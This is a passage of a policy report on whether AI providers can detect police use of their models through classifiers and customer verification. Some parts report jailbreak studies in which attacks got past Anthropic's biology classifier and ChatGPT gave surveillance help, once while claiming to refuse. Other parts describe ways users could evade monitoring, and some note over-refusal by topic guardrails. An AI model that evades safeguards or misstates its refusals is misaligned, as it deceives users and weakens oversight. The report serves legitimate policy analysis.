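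OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Microsoft offers a comparable exemption on its Azure OpenAI service to customers who don't want Microsoft to store their prompts or have people review them. Microsoft lists highly confidential work as one reason for the exemption, and a police force handling criminal justice data would have a good case for requesting it.

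### Finding 2,000 accounts in a million

Even with full access to the traffic, a provider has to find a small group in a large population. Suppose that 2,000 of its 1,000,000 business accounts do police work, and that its classifier flags 95% of those accounts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false positive rate). These numbers are illustrative, and real error rates have to come from tests, but a classifier with these rates would be rather good.

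- Police accounts flagged: 95% of 2,000, or 1,900.
- Other accounts flagged: 1% of 998,000, or 9,980.
- All accounts flagged: 11,880.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 1,900 out of 11,880, or 16%.

About five in six of the flagged accounts belong to insurers, solicitors, reporters and others who have broken no rule. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of non-police accounts, but there are 499 of these for every police account.

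Even if the classifier caught every police account, precision would rise only to 17%. Reducing false positives would help much more. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.19% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.02% for nine in ten to be right.

A precision of 16% is bad if the provider suspends every flagged account, but tolerable if it only reviews them. At ten minutes per account, 11,880 reviews would take 1,980 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, which a large provider can afford. The provider could also ask flagged customers what they do, which would annoy the nearly 10,000 who were wrongly flagged but would not cut off their access.

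The reviewer needs evidence that the classifier did not use. Suppose the provider checks billing records for signs of a public body, and police accounts are 20 times as likely as other accounts to show them. Before this check, the odds that a flagged account is doing police work are 1,900 to 9,980, or about 0.19 to 1. If the account shows these signs, the odds rise 20-fold to about 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79%.

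That figure applies only to accounts that show the signs. If 60% of police accounts and 3% of the others show them, the provider correctly identifies 1,140 police accounts and misidentifies about 300 others. Precision is then 79%, but recall falls from 95% to 57% because the provider misses police accounts without the signs, such as those of a force that pays with an ordinary company card. If the shares were 20% and 1%, precision would be the same because the ratio is the same, but recall would be 19%.

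All this assumes that the provider can see every police user. Suppose that, besides the 2,000 with direct accounts, another 2,000 reach the model through intermediaries that hide who they are. The classifier still finds 1,900, so its recall over all 4,000 police users is 47.5%. The provider could not detect the drop from its own data, because a test on its direct accounts would still show 95%, and it could report that figure honestly.

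### When the classifier repeats its mistakes

Watching an account for longer may not fix the false positives, because the classifier's errors may not be independent. Suppose the classifier judges single conversations and wrongly flags 1% of those that have nothing to do with the police. If its errors were independent, an innocent account with 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The provider might therefore act only after ten flags, a number that fewer than one such account in ten million would reach.

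The classifier's errors aren't independent, because the conversations in one account resemble each other. An insurer that handles traffic claims uploads witness statements every day, many with crime reference numbers. Whatever made the classifier mistake the first conversation for police work is probably present in the next 99. The overall error rate could be 1% because the classifier is wrong about nearly every conversation in 1% of accounts and hardly ever wrong about the rest. In that case a threshold of ten flags would protect almost none of the 9,980 innocent accounts, because they would exceed it within days.

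A classifier that misses one of a force's conversations may miss the others for the same reason. If the force's software strips reference numbers before sending anything, or its officers write in a language the classifier handles badly, the provider may learn no more from a thousand conversations than from one.

The second piece of evidence has the same problem. Multiplying the odds by 20 is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the classifier's errors, so that an insurer wrongly flagged by the classifier is no more likely than any other innocent account to look like a public body. Another classifier reading the same conversations would not be independent. If it confirmed all of the first classifier's correct flags and 80% of its mistakes, precision would rise only from 16% to 19%. Company registers, invoices and email domains are better evidence, because an insurer's paperwork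 differs from a police force's even when their prompts look alike.

A successful appeal may not last either. If the provider restores the insurer's account and changes nothing else, the insurer's next batch of statements will trigger the classifier again. To prevent this, the provider has to record that it has checked the insurer, but that gives the insurer some freedom to take on police work unnoticed.

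### What existing controls can do, and against whom

Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 mechanisms that a provider or regulator could use to build enforcement. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven intervene, for example by filtering outputs, limiting request rates or cutting off access. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. Two need integration work, two need research, and one, monitoring energy and cost per request, is speculative.

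The count of 15 covers products for billing, security and general abuse prevention, so it doesn't mean that a provider has 15 ways to find police users. The most relevant is account identity and request tracing, which links each request to a customer but not to a purpose. Many large models activate only some of their internal parts, called experts, for each request, and a provider could also log which ones. According to Ansari, the pattern may distinguish broad kinds of work, such as writing code and recalling facts. It is unlikely to distinguish a detective's summary from an insurer's, and no vendor in the study offers such logs to customers.

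Ansari then assessed each mechanism against opponents grouped by role and capability. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against an end user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service. Deployers, who build the model into their own systems, are harder to control. Nine mechanisms are adequate against a weak deployer, two against a moderately capable one, and none against a state. Three give partial protection against a state deployer: rate limits, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool use, and secure hardware that can prove what software it ran.

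Ansari based the ratings on documentation, not trials. The review covered material from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon based on a single guide of about 4,800 pages. Ansari used snapshots dated 22 May 2026 and searched them by keyword instead of reading them in full. A mechanism counted as currently deployable if at least one major provider had its technical basis in production. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

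A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five. The weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and the unweighted kappa was 0.53. With only seven items, changing a single rating would move the weighted score by about 0.13. This is weak evidence for the figure of 15, but the figure is probably close to right because it is fairly easy to check whether a company sells a product.

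The ratings against opponents are less reliable, because Ansari alone made them and nobody repeated them. The difference between six and three adequate mechanisms could easily reflect where Ansari drew the line between "partial" and "adequate". The zero for state deployers is more reliable, because Ansari generally rated the strongest design where vendors' designs differed, gave some credit for unreleased features, and still found no mechanism adequate. The mechanisms fall short because a state can run a model on its own machines, where the provider can't meter or filter its use.

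Few police forces are opponents of that kind. West Midlands Police, which used Copilot to search, was closer to the user with few resources. A national force that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre is in the same position as the state, whether or not it intends to evade anyone.

A provider that found most police users would still have trouble proving it to a government that had ordered the restriction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers the similar problem of checking that AI models do no banned research during an international halt to AI development. One option is to run classifiers on all prompts, outputs and tool use. Many companies already do this for other prohibited uses, so Scher expects little difficulty in adding another category. It would be much harder to show outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive. Users can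 disguise their work, and a model needs relatively few chips to run, so inspectors could be confident only if virtually all the relevant computers were monitored. Even if a provider told to keep out of policing showed inspectors every flag its classifier raised, they would still have to take its word about any traffic that did not go through the classifier.

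## Controlled tests of classifiers that infer the purpose of use

The example of 2,000 police accounts assumed a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. No one appears to have published a test of whether any real classifier can do this. Researchers have tested tools that label what a conversation is about, or what work the model is doing in it, and many do well, but recognising that the user works for the police is a different and harder task.

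### Subject, activity and sector

The text of a request to summarise a witness statement about a van and a cyclist shows the subject (a road accident) and the activity (summarising), but it may not show the sector, such as policing or insurance.

A classifier can correctly identify the subject of a conversation and still get the sector wrong. A provider that used a subject classifier to enforce a restriction on police use would flag a novelist who asks how detectives interview suspects, although the novelist is not doing police work. It would miss a detective who asks for a spreadsheet formula to total the payments in a fraud case, because the conversation is about spreadsheets.

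### How to build a usage-context classifier

The provider first chooses its labels. Governments publish standard lists of industries and occupations, and the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes nearly 20,000 work tasks, each linked to one or more occupations. Industry labels most closely match a sector restriction. Occupation labels fit less well, because police forces employ accountants and supermarkets employ investigators. Task labels are the easiest to apply, since the task is usually visible in the text, but many sectors share the same tasks.

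The large providers have published studies that label conversations by task. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic matched about a million Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. OpenAI matched about a million ChatGPT conversations, and Microsoft about 200,000 Copilot conversations, to broader work activities from the same database. The providers wanted to study how people use AI, so a particular user's employer hardly mattered.

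Next the provider chooses which signals the classifier will use. Besides the prompt, the provider may have the developer's system instructions, the tools that the model calls and the account's history. A call to a custody database is much better evidence of police work than a request to summarize a statement.

The provider can then write a prompt that describes the labels and have a general model apply them, or train a smaller model on labelled examples. A prompt is easy to revise. A small model is cheaper to run, but it needs examples, and a provider may have few conversations that it knows came from police officers. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a similar shortage at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The researchers had one language model write artificial examples while a second tried to tell them from real ones, and used the second model's reasons to improve the first. A provider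 could generate police conversations the same way. But if the artificial conversations contained more police jargon than real ones, the classifier would learn to look for jargon.

Most classifiers produce a score, so the provider must choose a threshold above which it acts. *Conf-Guard* (2026) reports a test of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on attempts to obtain harmful answers over several messages. With a threshold that wrongly refused 1% of harmless conversations, the classifier missed 99% of the attempts when it had no access to the conversation history. It missed 80% with a threshold that wrongly refused 5% of harmless conversations, and 65% with one that refused 15%. Other classifiers do much better, but all of them miss more harmful attempts when the threshold is set to refuse fewer harmless conversations.

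Finally, the provider combines the scores for each account, for instance by calculating the share of conversations flagged in a month. Human reviewers then check doubtful accounts against other evidence, such as invoices.

### Clio's test on invented conversations

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is probably the best-documented tool for finding out what people use a model for. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a language model then names the groups and sorts them into broader categories. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a provider could afford to run such a tool on a lot of traffic.

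To test Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, such as financial planning, in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without being given their topics, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think the test data caused part of the drop, because Claude did not readily write such conversations and some of the topics overlapped.

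The test is good evidence that Clio can recognise subjects, but weak evidence about rare sectors. This is partly because Claude wrote every conversation to fit a topic, so the topic was evident from the text. The test also covered only a few large categories. If police work made up 0.2% of conversations, a classifier could miss all of it and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Clio's design also makes a sector rule harder to enforce. It assigns categories to whole groups of conversation summaries, and it would probably group a detective's summaries with an insurer's. To protect privacy, Anthropic also instructs the model to leave private information out of its summaries, including anything that identifies a specific organisation. This first step should therefore remove the name of a police force, which may be the best clue in the conversation. For safety investigations, Anthropic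 drops some of Clio's other privacy steps and can then trace results to accounts. It could presumably build a version that kept employers' names, but its published tests don't cover one.

Anthropic's staff also checked Clio on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there, though many of these errors were subtle. The inaccurate summaries were mostly of long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some of the requests. If a detective asked about a shift rota, then a letter, then a suspect, the summary might therefore omit the question about the suspect.

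Clio has also helped Anthropic find errors in its other safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job applications, harmless programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the job applications triggered a classifier because, like attempts to track someone, they contain a lot of personal information. A classifier for detecting police use would probably wrongly flag insurers and solicitors in the same way, because their documents are full of names, dates and allegations.

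### How far people agree with the labels

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used Clio to label Claude conversations with O\*NET tasks. Because the full list was too long for one prompt, they arranged the tasks in a tree with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude chose a branch at each level. Human reviewers checked 150 conversations and found the label acceptable for 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the bottom.

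"Acceptable" is a lenient standard, because a checker who sees a plausible label may approve it without thinking of a better one. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) avoided this by having people choose labels without seeing Claude's answer. The study covered software tools that AI agents use and the servers that provide sets of these tools. People agreed with Claude on 78% of servers, but Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.32. For individual tools, agreement was 74% and kappa was 0.57. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when a few labels are so common that people would often agree by chance.

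People also disagree with one another about what work a user is doing. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, had three people judge which work activities matched the user's goal in 100 Copilot conversations. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. If people reading the same conversation can't agree, a provider will have trouble establishing that its classifier is right. A classifier that infers the user's sector could be easier to check, because a contract or an invoice can supply the correct answer.

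None of these labels records the user's employer. Handa and colleagues warn that a conversation labelled with an occupation may come from someone outside it. A nutrition question, for example, may come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals. About 23% of the conversations in their data were not for work, yet most of those still matched an occupational task. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) takes the same approach. Its instructions to the labelling model include an example in which a question about disease risk factors counts as work-related because it is relevant to healthcare professionals.

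Inferring an occupation from a task adds more guesswork. When several occupations shared a task, Handa and colleagues divided its conversations equally among them. If O\*NET linked summarising statements to detectives, claims adjusters and paralegals, each occupation would get a third of every such conversation. That may be sensible for estimating totals across an economy, but it would be useless for deciding whether to suspend one customer.

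### Guardrails that keep a model on its subject

Many businesses want a chatbot that discusses only their own products, and researchers have tested guardrails for this more directly. Lakara and colleagues built one for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash management service. They trained a small model on 250 real queries and 250 artificial off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries that people had labelled as on topic (154) or off topic (46).

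The trained model was right 76% of the time, but a guardrail that called every query on-topic would have been right 77% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and Lakara and colleagues also reported macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives on-topic and off-topic queries equal weight. The trained model scored 0.66, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, working from a prompt, scored 0.45. The same small model without the training scored 0.44, the same as a guardrail that approved every query would. Training helped, but even the best result was mediocre, although the subject was narrow and the bank had defined it itself.

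A guardrail can also refuse legitimate questions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open-weight models instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants and tested them with questions inside and outside their assigned subjects. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions and 71% of those disguised to look relevant. The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99% of legitimate questions but refused only 29% of the disguised ones in English. A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Newer models may do better.

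With more context, a classifier can raise fewer false alarms without catching many more violations. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock guardrail against rules from finance-sector policy documents. For three of these documents, the guardrail caught 40% to 47% of violations when given only the request, and wrongly flagged 9% to 16% of acceptable requests. When given the whole conversation, it caught 41% to 48% and wrongly flagged 4% to 6%.

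A subject guardrail could help a vendor keep its insurance tool from answering questions about murder inquiries, but it wouldn't stop a police force from using the tool to summarise statements about traffic accidents, because the vendor built the tool to do that.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had much tougher tests. They screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are named after the written rules, or constitution, used to produce their training data. The first published version refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds far less computation.

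The new system works in two stages. A simple detector called a probe uses the main model's internal signals while the model writes an answer, which takes almost no extra computation. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anyone. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

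Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Hired testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious breach if it succeeded on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious breaches found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, retested | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
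| One classifier that judges answers together with the questions | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% must have come from something other than the new design, because the previous generation refused only 0.073% when Anthropic retested it. The evidence on robustness is also weaker than readers might expect from 198,000 attempts. Testers found one serious breach, compared with about four expected at the previous generation's rate, and the difference could partly be luck.

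No tester got the final system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported that the strongest attack it tested evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier in at least 92% of attempts on each of three models.

A provider could use the two-stage design for a sector restriction, because the first stage takes so little compute that screening all traffic is practical. The probe may also help catch mistakes that a second separate classifier would repeat. On the testers' conversations, the probe's scores differed more from the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores differed from each other, so combining the probe with the classifier corrected more errors. A probe for police work would still need something distinctive in the conversation to detect.

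The 0.05% refusal rate is unlikely to carry over to a police classifier. Most people never ask about anything close to nerve agents, so most traffic is easy for a weapons classifier to classify correctly. Its mistakes mainly affect people whose work is closest to the forbidden subject. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A police classifier's mistakes would similarly affect insurers and solicitors, who far outnumber those scientists.

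### Surveillance requests in neutral language

Some police uses, such as surveillance, are harmful enough that a provider might try to detect them from the content of requests, whoever the user is. Surveillance can be hard to detect this way because requests for it often sound like ordinary engineering. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) submitted 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. Half were plain instructions, and half used known techniques for getting around refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used those techniques.

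The plain requests covered tasks such as planning camera networks, writing monitoring software and analysing personal data. ChatGPT treated many of them as routine technical questions. Twelve requests were the most worrying because they combined several kinds of surveillance, and ChatGPT helped with 11 of them. Hussain suggests that neutral wording about infrastructure, code or data analysis may not trigger classifiers trained on overtly harmful language. This is plausible because a shopping centre's security contractor and a secret police force would describe a camera network in much the same words.

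The study did not test that explanation directly. Hussain used two existing classifiers to grade ChatGPT's answers, not to screen the requests. In four cases ChatGPT said it was refusing but supplied usable code, and both classifiers wrongly gave those answers low scores for harm. They seem to have given more weight to the wording of the refusal than to the code.

OpenAI may have noticed the requests that ChatGPT answered, since a provider can flag a conversation for review without blocking it. The success rate of 60% for plain requests is not an estimate for real users, because one person labelled all the answers and Hussain chose the requests to cover a wide range of surveillance. A provider could also train a classifier on neutrally worded examples, but the classifier would then have to distinguish the secret police's requests from the shopping centre's, which again raises the problem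 of identifying the user.

### The closest tests of a user's line of work

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, came closest to testing whether a computer can recognise a user's occupation. They took the position of an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic. The size and timing of the messages can still reveal which specialised AI agents someone uses. A person who often uses debugging agents, for example, is probably a software engineer.

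Zhang and colleagues sorted 923 occupations into 12 groups and allowed the system three guesses per user. The right group was among the three guesses for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all 923 occupations. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people using the agents they preferred, though with so few people the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Accuracy rose when the system had information on more of the agents a person used, which suggests that account history would help a provider too.

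These results are well above chance, which would be 25% with groups of equal size, but far from good enough for enforcement. A system that names three of 12 groups for every user names each group for a quarter of users on average, so a provider that treated the guesses as flags might flag a quarter of its customers as police. Each group also combines occupations with similar work activities, so a detective could well be in the same group as an insurance investigator. Unless the customer has encrypted the messages, a provider can read them and should therefore do better than an eavesdropper, but how much better is unknown.

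*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a language model to infer occupations from social media profiles. Two researchers checked 200 users and could identify an occupation for only 66. The model usually found the occupation when the profile contained it. With chats, a provider should similarly expect good results only for users who mention their job.

### What laboratory tests leave out

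Most of these tests used samples with far more of the target category than real traffic contains. JPMorgan's test set was 23% off-topic, whereas police held only 0.2% of accounts in the earlier example. The samples are also too small to show whether a classifier's false positive rate is low enough for real traffic. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 150 innocent accounts, its true false positive rate could still be about 2%. In the earlier example, half the flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.19%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, a provider would need to test about 1,600 innocent accounts without a single error.

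Anthropic's published results also exclude business customers (Tamkin et al.; Handa et al.), so a police supplier that used the API could not appear in the data.

A classifier that does well on the day a restriction takes effect could also be much worse six months later, because real users adapt. After a few suspensions, some police users would start removing the force's name from their documents or making up a different one. Wybitul points out that users can make up any context they supply. The labelling studies don't measure this effect because the people in them had no reason to hide their work, unlike the testers who tried to evade the Constitutional Classifiers.

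Work split between several models is harder still to detect. A detective might transcribe an interview with one company's model, summarise it with another's and draft the report with a third. Each provider would see only a task that many other people also do. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio might miss misuse when the requests are spread over different models. The detective may not be trying to hide anything, since a model router can split the work this way to save money.

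A provider could run a much better test than any of these. It knows the sector of some customers from contracts and invoices, including any police forces it has approved. It could hide that information from the classifier, run it on a mix of police accounts and many accounts belonging to insurers, solicitors and reporters, and measure how many of the police accounts it found. The test customers would have to be different from those in the training data, or the classifier might just learn to recognise one force's template. Approved forces may also use the model more openly than unapproved ones, so the measured recall would probably be too high. The false positive rate would be more trustworthy, and the provider could use it to estimate how many customers it would wrongly accuse.

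## How AI providers check their customers

A provider can ask customers what sector they work in instead of guessing from their traffic. Banks already ask customers about themselves under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They verify who a customer is before opening an account, turn away people on sanctions lists, and then watch for transactions that don't fit the customer's profile. AI providers have borrowed this procedure, mainly to decide who may use their models for security research or biology. These checks were not designed for policing, but they show what a provider can learn about a customer's line of work.

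The early proposals were for checks on AI developers. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks by the cloud companies that rent chips to these developers. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety, describes a scheme in which the cloud company would keep records on each developer and tell the US government about suspicious activity, such as a developer using far more computing power than its stated project needs. This could help a government find out who is training powerful models. It would not reveal who uses the models afterwards, because the developer's customers never deal with the cloud company. AI companies have put a separate idea into practice, which is to check the users of their models.

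### What each step reveals about sector

In a full check, the provider confirms the customer's identity, verifies the business and its owners, records the intended use, assigns a risk tier, watches for conduct that doesn't fit the customer's profile, and checks again later. How much these steps reveal depends on whether the applicant is, for example, a police force, a software contractor that works for the force and for several insurers, or an officer with a personal account.

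Providers learn almost nothing about a customer's sector from checking their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check run by the company Persona, in which the user shows a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar check. The officer would pass either one as a private person. Anthropic does not accept employee badges and OpenAI does not accept company badges, so an officer who wanted to declare an employer would have trouble doing so at this step.

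The business check easily identifies the police force, because a name like West Midlands Police shows what the organisation is. Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and OpenAI may compare what it receives with business registers or tax records. OpenAI is confident enough about recognising public bodies that it has promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, part of its cyber defence programme, under an agreement with the US government that began in October 2026. The contractor's records, however, show only a software company. Neither provider's list of requirements mentions the company's owners, whom a bank would want to identify. Knowing the owners wouldn't help much here, since police forces rarely own their contractors.

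A provider learns which sector a contractor works for only if it asks about the work. On OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, applicants must state whether they are a government entity or are applying in direct support of work for one. An honest police contractor would have to say yes, but so would a firm that secures a health ministry's network. A provider restricting police use would therefore need a narrower question.

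Some contractors willingly answer providers' questions about their work. TRULEO, an American company whose voice assistant helps police officers write reports, issued a press release announcing that OpenAI had approved its product. The company could hardly have hidden that it serves the police, and approval is good advertising. A contractor that does occasional work for one police force has less to gain from answering.

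A false answer can still be useful to the provider later. The terms of OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* make it a material breach of contract to give false information on the application or to fail to report that an answer is out of date. A similar term for police work would give OpenAI the same advantage as a purpose stated in a contract.

The provider then decides how much scrutiny the applicant needs. Some checks require no judgement. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that companies offering biological AI tools refuse anyone on the US government's sanctions and export-control lists, but there is no comparable list of everyone who works for the police. Anthropic came closer to a sector test in an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page. It said it took a more cautious approach to organisations that primarily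 serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the higher risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capabilities. The word "primarily" would probably exclude a contractor whose customers are nine insurers and one police force from this more cautious approach.

Monitoring becomes easier once a customer has declared a purpose. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a user who claims to analyse mitochondrial genomes but generates sequences resembling viral proteins. That mismatch would lead to a closer review, whereas a developer of influenza vaccines could generate the same sequences without prompting one. Similarly, a bakery that uploads custody records would raise questions. But if the contractor has declared only its insurance work, its witness statements will look normal.

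The earlier example of a million business accounts shows how far this depends on honesty. The classifier flagged 1,900 police accounts and 9,980 others. Suppose 80% of the others have declared work that explains the flag, such as insurance or law, and the provider clears them, leaving 1,996. If 20% of the flagged police accounts have declared the same sort of work, the provider clears those too, leaving 1,520. Precision rises from 16% to 43%. But if police users learn to declare such work on 80% of their flagged accounts, the same share as for the other accounts, only 380 police accounts remain. Precision falls back to 16%, and the provider finds just 19% of all police accounts.

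A later check matters most for companies that change their business, like the insurers' supplier that gave true answers at first but started selling to police forces after a year. A provider could repeat its questions every year, which costs little and doesn't rely on the customer remembering to report a change.

### The programmes now running

OpenAI began verifying organisations in 2025. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that developers would need a government-issued ID to unlock the company's most advanced models. Around the same time, Anthropic was manually vetting the users it exempted from certain safety classifiers. It looked at whether the organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

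The larger programmes followed in 2026, starting with cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, which is much the same reason Wybitul gave for virology. OpenAI therefore decided to refuse verified defenders less often, and later gave some of them a more permissive model.

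| Programme | Who can join | Main evidence | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | API customers | Business records, stated activities or use, ID | Some advanced models and features |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak | Individuals, security teams, some governments | Identity and professional use; more for higher tiers | Fewer refusals on security work; more permissive models at the top |
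| OpenAI biology research access | Organisations | Affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution | Biology work on OpenAI's mainline models |
| Anthropic cyber programme: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | ID or business check, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic cyber programme: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of testing work | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
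| Anthropic cyber programme: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic life sciences programme | A first group of US organisations | Vetting in partnership with the US government | Professional biology on Claude Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has the most detailed published requirements. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.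 But it accepts an organisation's own attestation that it has security controls such as background checks and company-managed devices.

Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients' security needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme for starting a service without that approval. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves.

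A similar rule would suit police contractors well, because it would make them disclose that they work for someone else. Anthropic's list of what to prepare for a managed service covers how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but not the customers' names. Adding the names would be a small change to the form, and they would probably be the most informative item on it for enforcing a sector restriction.

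According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the generally available Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable passes life sciences research queries to a less capable model. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research. In September 2026, the software vendor IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only. OpenAI places more obligations on its biology customers, who must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms.

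AI providers have published few figures on their customer checks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but these figures were targets rather than counts. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) reports that by July the company had cyber partnerships with eight allied countries and with EU institutions. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has delayed the latter. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, has an account by a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it refused or how many approved users later abused their access, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the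 programmes are.

OpenAI's approval process for police is less standardised than any of these. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Under its national security principles, it also weighs human rights, democratic oversight and the legal framework, so a government doesn't qualify just by being a US ally. OpenAI expects its decisions to set precedents but has promised to share those precedents only within the company, so a police force can't look up how OpenAI treated a similar request from another force.

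Being a verified public body doesn't settle this question either. A federal police agency approved for Daybreak Blue could use it to secure its own network, but would presumably need separate approval from OpenAI to use it in an investigation.

### When the US government approved the customers

For a short time in the summer of 2026, the US government had a direct say in who could use the newest models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. Anthropic had worried officials by warning that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit.

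Around the middle of June, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, which it did not name. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer version, stayed offline.

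Anthropic's restrictions lasted about three weeks. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported on 3 July that both models were back. Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, linked Fable's worldwide return to the lifting of US export controls. OpenAI called its limit temporary and expected broader availability "in the coming weeks".

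Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the approvals, saying that the administration was choosing customers company by company with no law, process or oversight. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline. OpenAI did not want government approval to become the long-term default. But the government has kept a role since then, and Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government.

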